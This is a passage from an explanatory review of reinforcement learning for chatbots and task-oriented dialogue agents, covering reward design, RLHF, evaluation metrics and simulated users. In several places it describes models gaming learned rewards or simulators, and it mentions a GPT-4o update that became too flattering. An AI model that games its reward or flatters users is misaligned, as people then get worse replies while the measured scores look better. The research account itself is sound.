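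Learning when to stop produced a large gain only on an artificial task. Shen, Huang and colleagues gave ReasoNet a written list of the links between 18 points and asked whether a path led from one point to another. ReasoNet answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. The same network without the gate that decides when to stop always answered after its 25th step, and it was correct on 79.0%. Some paths were one link long and others thirteen, so the number of steps mattered far more than it does for a typical SQuAD question.

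Pre-training improved reading comprehension more than RL did. In the SAN paper's comparison of single models, the best model used word representations from a large pre-trained language model and scored 78.6 on the test set, against 76.8 for SAN. In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues applied RL to question answering differently, training language models to decide when to run another web search before answering. The reward again depends on whether the final answer is right.

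### A reward for conversation without a goal

Because open conversation has no task to complete, it has no well-defined reward either, which Gao and colleagues consider a main challenge for RL.

Neural chatbots of the time usually learned to predict the next line of recorded conversations. They often said "I don't know", because that reply is common in the data and fits almost any message. They also got stuck repeating themselves. When two copies of one such model talked to each other, one said it was going to the restroom, the other answered "See you later", and they repeated that phrase until the conversation ended.

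In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to correct this by rewarding whole conversations. Gao and colleagues describe the work as the first use of RL in a chatbot that generates its own replies from start to finish. The state is the last two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the action $a$ is any sentence the network can produce, each of which receives three rewards.

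*Ease of answering* penalizes a sentence that invites a dull reply. Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used the supervised model to estimate how likely each one was to follow:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{\log p(d_k\mid a)}{n_k}$$

Here $d_k$ is the $k$-th dull reply on the list and $n_k$ is the number of words in it. The reward is higher when the dull replies are less likely.

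*Information flow* penalizes an agent for repeating itself. If $h_{p_i}$ and $h_{p_{i+1}}$ are the network's representations of two consecutive turns by the same agent, then

$$r_2 = -\log\cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The cosine measures how similar the two turns are. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.1, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3.

*Semantic coherence* keeps the agent from earning the other two rewards with nonsense:

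$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid q_i,p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i\mid a)$$

The first term is high when the reply is likely given the conversation so far. The second comes from a model that predicts the previous message from the reply, and it is high when that message is likely. "I don't know" scores low on the second term because it could follow almost any message. The total reward is $0.25r_1 + 0.25r_2 + 0.5r_3$.

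Training had three stages. The network first learned by supervised learning from about 80 million pairs of lines in film subtitles. It then learned by RL to raise the coherence score of single replies. In the last stage, two copies of the network talked to each other, beginning with a message from the data, for two turns at first and later for up to five. The objective was the expected sum of rewards over the whole conversation:

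$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(a_i,[p_i,q_i])\Big]$$

A policy gradient then multiplied the update for each reply by this total, so a reply could gain credit for what it led to later.

Li and colleagues compared the result with the plain supervised model and with a version that generated several candidate replies and picked the one with the best coherence score.

| Measure | Supervised | Supervised, best candidate | RL |
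|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turns before a dull or repeated reply | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct word pairs as a share of all words | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The comparison in the first row favors RL by design, because the reward penalized almost exactly the faults that ended a conversation. A conversation ended when an agent gave one of the listed dull replies or repeated most of its previous turn.

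The human judgments are more informative. Crowd workers compared the RL model with the best-candidate model. Judging the quality of single replies, they preferred the RL model 40% of the time and the other model 36%, with the rest tied. Li and colleagues do not consider this a significant gain. The workers found the RL model's replies easier to respond to in 52% of cases, against 23% for the other model. When judges read whole five-turn conversations, they preferred the RL model 72% of the time and the other model 12%. The gain came almost entirely from how replies fitted together over several turns, which is consistent with an objective that scores the conversation rather than the next reply.

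All of these conversations were between two copies of the same model, and the judges only read them. A person talking to the RL model might have found some of its new habits tiresome, such as often ending its turn with a question ("I'm 16, why are you asking?"). The model could still get caught in longer loops, asking for the other agent's age, then its name, then its age again, because its state covered only the last two turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rewards can't cover everything that makes a good conversation and that rewards from people would be better.

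### Why automatic scores mislead

The RL model had a lower BLEU score than the best-candidate model, although judges preferred the RL model's conversations. BLEU measures only overlap with the recorded reply. If someone asks "Do you play football?" and the recorded reply is "No, I don't," then "Yes. I love football!" is just as suitable but scores close to zero because the two replies share only the word "I". *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists among the main drawbacks of such metrics that they cannot allow for the huge range of acceptable replies in a natural conversation.

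*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic scores for chatbot replies with human ratings. The two correlated very weakly on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system.

Gao and colleagues object that this test was too harsh because it compared scores one sentence at a time. BLEU's inventors designed it for whole collections of text, and even in translation its scores for single sentences agree poorly with human ratings. Gao and colleagues cite a dialogue study in which the rank correlation between word-overlap scores and human ratings rose from 0.1 for single replies to nearly 0.5 for groups of 100. BLEU is therefore somewhat useful for comparing systems over a large test set, but at a correlation of 0.5 a better chatbot could easily score lower.

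Another option is to train a network to predict human ratings. One such metric reached a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings on single replies, far better than BLEU. But if researchers use a learned metric as a training reward, the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the metric's millions of weights instead of talking better. Gao and colleagues call this "gaming" the metric and note that it can happen without the developers noticing. BLEU is harder to exploit because it has almost no adjustable parameters. Researchers could keep retraining the metric on the chatbot's newest replies, but training two networks against each other is often unstable, and a metric that keeps changing can't be used to track progress over the years.

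### A chatbot for the Alexa Prize

Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize gave university teams real users who rated each conversation, which Li and colleagues lacked. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the entry from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It combined 22 responders, including hand-written templates, a question-answering service, a program that opened new topics and networks that retrieved or wrote replies. At each turn the responders proposed candidate replies and a policy picked one, though certain replies, such as the chatbot's own name, bypassed the policy.

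The first policy was trained on almost 200,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, that crowd workers gave for how appropriate a candidate reply was. A network learned to predict these ratings from 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, and the policy chose the candidate with the highest predicted rating. Four other policies started from this supervised policy's weights.

Two of the four used RL on a few thousand recorded conversations. The recordings came from an older policy, so the training had to correct for the difference:

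$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\;r$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the reply and $r$ the reward. If the old policy picked a reply half the time and the new one would pick it a tenth of the time, that example gets a weight of one fifth. In the first version, the reward was the user's final rating divided evenly over the turns, with zero for any reply that drew a negative comment. The second version used a learned reward, as did another policy that did not use RL. This learned reward was trained on only 4,340 rated conversations and predicted users' ratings poorly, with a rank correlation of just 0.19.

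The last policy used Q-learning in a simplified simulation, which tracked only the dialogue act of the user's last message (one of ten), its tone (positive, negative or neutral), and whether it was generic. For each combination, the simulation drew a matching recorded conversation and let the policy choose a reply. The crowd-rating model supplied the reward, and another network predicted the type of the next message. The policy could therefore learn how a reply affects later turns, but not far ahead, because the largest discount factor Serban and colleagues tried was 0.5, which gives a reward two turns away a quarter of its full weight.

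Serban and colleagues ran several A/B tests, which assign each user to a policy at random. In the first, from July 29 to August 6, 2017, about 200 users rated each policy. They left out returning users. The "simple rule" in the table uses the question-answering service's reply if there is one and a template reply otherwise.

| Policy | Average rating (95% interval) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
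| Simple rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 |
| Supervised | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 |
| Supervised, learned reward | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 |
| RL on recordings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 |
| RL on recordings, learned reward | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 |

The average for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92, and for the finalists 3.31.

Q-learning's lead of 0.35 over the supervised policy is one of the few measurements of RL's effect on open conversation with real users. Both policies used the same responders and features, and the Q-learning policy started from the supervised policy's weights. Q-learning's lead over the simple rule is less certain. Serban and colleagues report it as significant on a one-tailed test, but their published intervals imply a two-tailed p-value of about 0.06. Picking the best of six policies from one test also tends to overstate how good that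 policy is. Users who left no rating are missing from the averages and may have been the least satisfied.

The other RL policies gained little or nothing over supervised learning. Before the tests with real users, RL on recordings had the highest estimated rating, 2.45 against 2.08 for Q-learning, but Serban and colleagues had warned that this estimate was biased in its favor. In the tests, it produced the longest conversations, but users rated it no higher than the simple rule. They also made slightly more negative comments than users of the Q-learning policy, so some of the extra turns may have come from people repeating themselves in frustration. If so, conversation length, a common measure of a chatbot's success, can be misleading.

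Crowd ratings of single replies did not show Q-learning's advantage. The Q-learning policy averaged 2.64, the supervised policy 2.63 and RL on recordings 2.61, each with a margin of 0.04. As in the film-subtitle experiment, the benefit of RL appeared only when people judged whole conversations. Serban and colleagues attribute this benefit to riskier replies. The supervised policy often gave safe, generic template replies. In those cases, the Q-learning policy more often offered a fact, asked an opening question or quoted a newspaper, which could go wrong but gave the user something to respond to.

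### Rewards learned from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned from example replies. It uses a learned reward, like the weak one in the Montreal experiment, but with far more data. The people who supply that data only choose the better of two replies, which is simpler than rating a reply on a scale.

1. *Comparisons.* The model writes several replies to the same prompt $x$, and a person chooses the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$.
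2. *Reward model.* A second network learns to give each reply a score $R(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

3. *Policy update.* The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and RL changes the language model's weights to maximise

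$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. If a reply becomes ten times as likely as under $\pi_0$, the penalty is $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over replies, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the same measure of drift that appears in the GRPO formula for task agents. The coherence reward in the film-subtitle experiment had a similar effect, since it favored replies to which the supervised model assigned high probability.

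The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes a reply 2.7 times as likely relative to other replies. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the reward model's scores, including its errors, almost entirely override the starting model's probabilities.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the damage those mistakes can do in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As RL moved the policy away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed the curve

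$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend mainly on the size of the small reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, and any further training makes the replies worse by the standard that matters. The penalty for drift did not raise this peak in their experiments. It acted much like stopping the training earlier. Something similar can happen with real users, as when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 that had learned partly from users' ratings and become too flattering.

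### How much the RL stage adds

The best-known evidence for RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to GPT-3. After the full training process, people preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The effect is large, but it reflects supervised training as well as RL.

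Ouyang and colleagues also compared the stages at the same model size, using prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. The original model did worst. Adding well-chosen examples to the prompt helped, supervised training on demonstrations helped more, and adding the RL stage to the supervised model gave the best results. Some of this last gain may come from extra data and not from RL itself, because the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the supervised model had never used those comparisons. Direct preference optimization can learn from the same kind of comparisons without RL.

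The judges in this experiment graded one reply at a time. RLHF also usually ends an episode when the model finishes its reply, so the reward, like a static evaluation, does not reflect what the user says next. Li and colleagues and the Montreal team set broader goals in the 2010s, using rewards that covered several turns.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that isolate an RL stage have mostly used rewards based on a clear right answer. The four-way comparison by Zhao and colleagues scores whole conversations, but only by whether a simulated customer's request was fulfilled. *Grounded in Reality* reports gains on single decisions in recorded conversations. Neither study measures whether people enjoy or benefit from an open conversation. The 2017 evidence on that question is still unusually direct, because users talked to the supervised and RL versions of the same chatbot and rated the whole conversation.

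## Training and testing with simulated users

Most of the gains reported for task agents came from experiments with simulated users, which are usually used for both training and testing. A high score may mean that the agent serves users well, or only that it has learned how one simulator behaves. Researchers have checked this by switching simulators and by repeating the tests with people.

### A goal and a stack of intentions

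The PyDial benchmark and many movie-booking experiments use an *agenda-based* simulator, which follows hand-written rules. In the movie-booking simulator by Li and colleagues, each dialogue starts from a goal that the agent cannot see. A typical goal has two parts:

| What the user knows | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| moviename = Batman v Superman | theater |
| date = tomorrow | starttime |
| numberofpeople = 3 | ticket |

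Every goal includes the ticket, which stands for the booking itself. Li and colleagues drew their goals from the movie dialogues they had labeled, so the combinations resemble what real customers asked for. The simulator picks one goal at random and keeps its pending intentions on a *stack*, a list where items come and go only at the top. A dialogue with this goal might run as follows:

1. The stack holds a question about the theater and, beneath it, one about the start time. The user's first turn is usually a question and includes the film's name, so the simulator asks which theater is showing *Batman v Superman*.
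2. The agent asks for the date instead of answering. The simulator leaves its question on the stack, puts "date = tomorrow" on top, says it and removes it.
3. The agent names a theater. The simulator removes that question and asks about the start time, which is now at the top.
4. The agent gives a time and asks how many tickets to book. The simulator removes the question about the time, then adds, says and removes "numberofpeople = 3".
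5. The agent announces that it is ready to book. The simulator checks that the stack is empty and that the tickets match the goal.

The dialogue succeeds only if the agent answers every question and books the right tickets within the turn limit. If no showing fits the goal and the agent correctly says so, the simulator still records a failure.

The rules produce dialogue acts. Templates turn most of these into sentences, and a neural network writes sentences for the rest. Because each step depends on the goal, the simulated user never contradicts itself. It also never changes its goal, though Li and colleagues suggest adding this ability. An expert has to write new rules for each domain.

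### Simulators learned from conversations

The alternative is to learn the user's behavior from recorded dialogues. The earliest models of this kind estimated

$$P(a_u \mid a_m)$$

the probability that the user performs act $a_u$ after the agent's act $a_m$. Such a model considers only the agent's last act and knows nothing of the user's goal, so its user might ask for tickets for Friday and then confirm Sunday. Layla El Asri and two co-workers addressed both faults in 2016 with a recurrent network. At each turn, the network receives the agent's last act, any conflict between the agent's information and the goal, and the status of the user's constraints and requests.

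Learned simulators need labeled conversations instead of rules. Li and colleagues warn that any learned model makes mistakes, and that an RL agent that practises with it for thousands of dialogues may learn to exploit them. The agent can then "succeed" in conversations that no real user would accept, which makes its policy look better than it is.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They built six simulators for the restaurant dialogues in MultiWOZ. Three chose the user's next act by rules and an agenda, and three learned to choose it from the data. In each group, one simulator worded the act with templates, one retrieved a real user's sentence, and one wrote a new sentence with a neural network. In the learned group, this last simulator was a single network that handled every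 step.

Shi and colleagues trained one RL policy with each simulator and then ran 200 conversations between every policy and every simulator. Each column of the table is a policy, labeled by the simulator used to train it, and each row except the last is a simulator used to test it. Bold marks a policy's score on the simulator it was trained with. For the last row, 100 crowd workers per policy judged whether the agent had solved their problem, with partial solutions counting as half.

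| Tested on | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | **97.5%** | 96.0% | 79.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Rules, retrieved | 54.0% | **90.0%** | 78.5% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| Rules, generated | 72.5% | 97.5% | **95.0%** | 35.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Learned, templates | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | **99.0%** | 96.5% | 73.0% |
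| Learned, retrieved | 92.5% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | **93.5%** | 63.0% |
| Learned, one network | 77.0% | 82.0% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 70.5% | **77.0%** |
| Average | 82.0% | 93.5% | 88.2% | 61.6% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| People | 81.4% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 60.7% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy usually does best with the simulator it was trained with. Their figures support this only in part, since the policy trained with the simulator being tested scored highest on three of the six. The difference between policies trained with learned and rule-based simulators is much larger. Those trained with learned simulators succeeded only 20% to 36% of the time with rule-based ones, while those trained with rule-based simulators succeeded at least 77% of the time with learned ones. Shi and colleagues explain that the learned simulators mostly followed the most common paths in the data.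 The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, so their policies had practised handling that question.

People preferred the policy trained with the simulator that combined rules with retrieved sentences. At the end of training, this policy ranked fifth of six in success rate on its own simulator, but it had the highest average success rate across all six simulators. Its simulator also had the largest vocabulary, at 383 words compared with 180 for the simulator that used rules and templates, which probably prepared the policy for varied phrasing.

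Ten volunteers also read dialogues and rated the simulators themselves. They gave the highest overall score, 4.74, to the learned simulator with templates, although crowd workers judged the policy it trained to be the second worst. The simulator that trained the best policy scored 3.74. Readers prefer fluent, coherent dialogues, but a policy seems to benefit more from practice with a wide range of situations.

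### How far simulated scores agree with human ones

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, compared 16 complete dialogue systems on MultiWOZ in simulation and then tested five of them with people. The simulator followed an agenda and conversed in sentences retrieved from the MultiWOZ data. For each of the five systems, 100 crowd workers held a conversation and judged whether it had succeeded.

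| System | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, hand-written policy | 80.9% | 62% |
| Neural state tracker, hand-written policy | 27.8% | 27% |
| Separate modules, reply policy tuned by RL | 47.7% | 23% |
| Neural state tracker, reply policy tuned by RL | 40.4% | 14% |
| One network from end to end | 48.5% | 23% |

Four of the five systems did 19 to 26 points worse with people than with the simulator. The correlation between simulated and human results ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 across systems. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the agents and the simulator having learned from the same limited set of conversations. They conclude that simulation greatly overestimates performance but remains a valid substitute for human tests early in development.

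That conclusion holds for finding a clear winner, because the first system led by a wide margin in both tests. The other four are harder to rank. The second system came last in simulation and second with people, but its 4-point lead over two of the others could easily be chance with 100 conversations each. Both systems with an RL-tuned policy lost about half their score or more when tested with people, so the simulated results alone would have been a misleading basis for claims about RL.

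Human tests have their own limits. Recruited testers are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and small differences go undetected. If two agents have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations with each agent. For 70% and 75%, that is about 1,250 conversations per agent. The KB-InfoBot trial had only about 110 per agent, so it had little chance of confirming the RL policy's small lead in simulation. Recruited testers also pursue goals that somebody handed them and lose nothing if the agent fails.

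Real users bring their own tasks and can be far more numerous, so their behavior is better evidence. A company can assign them to agents at random, as the Montreal team did in the Alexa Prize. But a company that tries out a weak policy on real users risks annoying them and disrupting its service. This risk is a strong reason to start with simulated users, and also a reason not to rely on them alone.

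### Deep Dyna-Q

Instead of choosing between real and simulated users, an agent can learn from both. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, trained a movie-booking agent that holds a few real conversations and builds its own simulator from them. The method repeats three steps:

1. *Direct reinforcement learning.* The agent talks to a real user, stores the dialogue and updates its deep Q-network.
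2. *World-model learning.* A second network, the *world model*, learns from the stored dialogues to predict how the user will respond.
3. *Planning.* The agent holds $K$ dialogues with the world model and updates the same Q-network from them.

The world model receives the dialogue state $s$ and the agent's last action $a$. It computes a shared representation $h$, from which it predicts the reward $r$, the user's next act $a^u$ and the probability $t$ that the dialogue ends:

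$$h = \tanh(W_h(s,a)+b_h),\qquad r = W_r h + b_r$$

$$a^u = \text{softmax}(W_a h + b_a),\qquad t = \text{sigmoid}(W_t h + b_t)$$

Peng and colleagues first ran the whole method in simulation, using the agenda-based movie simulator in place of real users. They then repeated it with people, who talked to the agents while the agents were still learning. The table gives success rates after a given number of "real" dialogues. DQN is the agent without planning. All the agents started with 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based agent in memory.

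| Agent | Simulator, 100 | Simulator, 300 | People, 100 | People, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 42.6% | 64.8% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Deep Dyna-Q, $K=5$ | 60.6% | 73.7% | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| Deep Dyna-Q, $K=10$ | 66.2% | 78.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |
| Deep Dyna-Q, $K=10$, world model never updated | 58.8% | 64.1% | not tested | not tested |
| DQN with ten times as many real dialogues | 79.4% | 83.6% | not tested | not tested |

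The plain DQN needed about 180 dialogues to reach 50% success on the simulator's learning curves, while Deep Dyna-Q with $K=10$ needed about 50. Planning did not fully replace real experience, because the DQN with ten times as many real dialogues did better throughout. When Peng and colleagues froze the world model after its initial training, the agent ended no better than the plain DQN, so the world model also had to keep learning.

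The experiment with people is rare because the agents learned directly from them. After 100 dialogues, Deep Dyna-Q was completing about half of its tasks, while the plain DQN had not completed any and was still asking for information in a fixed order. In one conversation, the user kept asking which theaters were available while the DQN kept asking which theater the user wanted.

The five agents in this experiment used 1,500 conversations in total, and each agent's result averages only two runs. Peng and colleagues also report success rates after 200 dialogues (73.3% against 45.5% for the DQN), but these figures are less certain because the paper describes each run as 150 dialogues long. The experiment shows that planning reduces the number of conversations RL needs. It cannot show that the resulting agent is better than good rules, because none of the agents was a finished hand-written policy.

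Planning can also do harm. Bad simulated dialogues help an untrained agent but hold back a good one, so Peng and colleagues reduced $K$ late in training by a hand-set schedule. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, replaced the schedule with a third network, the *discriminator* $D$, which estimates the probability that a dialogue $x$ came from a real user. It learns by maximising

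$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The agent learns from a simulated dialogue only if $D(x)$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, meaning the discriminator cannot distinguish the dialogue from a real one.

Without the schedule, Deep Dyna-Q with $K=10$ declined from 57.3% success after 100 rounds of training to 48.0% after 300. When Su and colleagues also froze its world model, its success rate fell to 0%. Adding the discriminator prevented the decline, and the agent's success rate rose from 63.3% to 66.7%. The plain DQN was behind early in training, at 44.7%, but finished ahead, at 78.7%.

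The figures are also noisy, because each comes from only 150 test dialogues. After 300 rounds, the version whose discriminator never learned during training reached 74.0%, beating the version with a trained discriminator, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method. Su and colleagues report that the version with a trained discriminator significantly outperformed both rivals in tests with people. They took the agents for that trial from round 100, when this version had a large lead in simulation.

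### Language models as customers

Since about 2024, the usual simulated user has been a large language model with written instructions. In τ-bench, for example, the simulated customer reveals its goal gradually and ends the conversation when the goal is met. Nobody has to write rules for each domain, and the model can respond to anything the agent says. But as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes, this customer can't decide against a purchase, because its instructions already make it willing to buy.

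*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks. The people played the customer from the same written instructions as the simulators, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, and the highest was 77.8%, about 14 points above the rate with people.

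The simulated customers were easier to serve. The following figures compare GPT-4o in the customer's role with the people, as shares of the customer's turns:

| Behavior | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Turns that switch strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers gave a name and waited, while simulated ones tended to supply their email address and order number at once. People complained when the agent made a mistake, but simulated customers politely tried another approach. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against one another.

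τ-bench's scores also often differed from customers' opinions of the conversations. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Customers may be wrong in some of these cases, since they can't see whether the database is right. But several RL agents for customer service learn from a similar reward, so part of their training may push them toward outcomes that customers don't value.

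Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the size and direction of the gap depend on the task. They ran GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels set by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated attempts, and had people in four countries try them.

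American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was 50% by design, because the six levels ran from 0% to 100%. This small difference hides larger ones, which Seshadri and colleagues measured with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. On tasks that always failed in simulation, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they managed only 39.0%.

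Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from the selection method, since a task can fail five times in a row by bad luck. Luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The gap also varied among people. Agents succeeded with 50.6% of Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group.

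*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-ended help, compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from 16 kinds of chatbot application. The simulated users mostly failed to reproduce the friction that real users bring to a conversation, so testing with them could overstate how well a chatbot performs.

A comparison between two agents can still be fair when success rates are inflated, if both agents benefit equally. The τ-bench studies with people can't show whether they do, since their main comparisons use one agent each. The cross-test by Shi and colleagues gives reason to doubt it, because the order of their policies changed with the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* therefore recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

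### Models trained to behave like users

A language model trained to be a helpful assistant may be poorly suited to playing an impatient customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained UserLM-8b, a model with 8 billion weights, to predict the user's messages in about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The model receives a general summary of what the user wants and also learns when to end the conversation.

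As a simulated user, UserLM-8b varied its opening messages about as much as real users did, and much more than GPT-4o did. Among ordinary assistant models, better assistants made worse simulated users. When GPT-4o was the assistant on coding and math problems, its success rate fell from 74.6% with a simulated user based on GPT-4o to 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

An assistant may score lower because the simulated user is confused, so a lower score doesn't prove that the simulator is more realistic. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the realism index, below most of the leading general-purpose models. It gave nearly twice as many names and order numbers per turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes the low success rates with such specialized models to their trouble following complex role-playing instructions. UserLM-8b was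 trained on general chat, where users don't have to follow a detailed script.

The most useful test of a user simulator is whether training with it makes an agent better at helping people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used RL to train copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, on whole conversations of up to five user messages, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model trained further on real users' messages. The reward was the average of two other language models' scores for each conversation, from 0 to 10.

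In a study with 283 people, the assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 50.6% (±4.2) of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no clear gain, although its reward had risen during training. The assistant that had practised with the trained user model won 58.1% (±3.8) against the original and 57.3% (±3.8) against the other RL assistant. People therefore judged that RL had improved the open-ended assistant only when the simulated user had learned from human data.

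Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements:

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model, with a personality | 61.3% |
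| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| Trained on real users' messages, 32 billion weights | 75.0% |

The first four simulators had 14 billion weights each, and a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain. The trained user models had their largest lead in creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends on following the user's wishes over several messages. In math and coding, the two types of training gave similar results. The trained user models and the WildBench tasks come from different parts of the same collection of conversations, which is a reason for caution about the WildBench results. The study with people does not have this problem.

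Suh and colleagues found that assistants that had practised with role-playing models did much worse with the trained user model, while the assistant that had practised with the trained user model also did well with the role-playing ones. In 2019, by contrast, policies trained with rule-based simulators carried over best, and policies trained with simulators learned from data did worst. Variety may be the common factor. The best simulator in 2019 used sentences from real people and rules that covered unusual requests, and the best one in 2026 reproduced the varied ways people write to a chatbot.

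Realistic simulated users are hard to build, and their realism is hard to measure. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests measures of realism by distorting simulated users' behavior in ten ways and checking whether each measure detects the distortion. Comparing groups of users is not enough, because a simulated user can match the average person and still pursue the wrong goal or ignore a constraint.

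*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses RL to train a successor, UserLM-2.0, directly for realism. Using a discriminator that was trained only once made the simulator worse, because the simulator learned to score well with the discriminator in ways that made its conversations easier to recognise as fake. Real conversations still scored well above UserLM-2.0 on the measures its training optimized.

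## Adapting to new domains

Gao and colleagues hoped that agents trained with deep learning and RL would adapt efficiently to new domains. Researchers use "adapt" for four different things, and success at one is weak evidence for the others:

- *Retraining*: engineers run the same learning algorithm again in each domain, and every agent starts from nothing.
- *Domain extension*: designers add slots or intents to an agent already in use, and the agent goes on learning.
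- *Domain transfer*: an agent starts in a new domain with what it learned elsewhere, then trains on a small amount of new data.
- *Working in an unseen domain*: the agent has no training data from the domain at all.

Most of the gains described so far come from retraining. Casanueva and colleagues, for example, trained each algorithm separately for restaurants and for laptops. Their benchmark shows that engineers can reuse an algorithm in a new domain, but only after training it on thousands of dialogues from that domain.

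### Adding slots to a working agent

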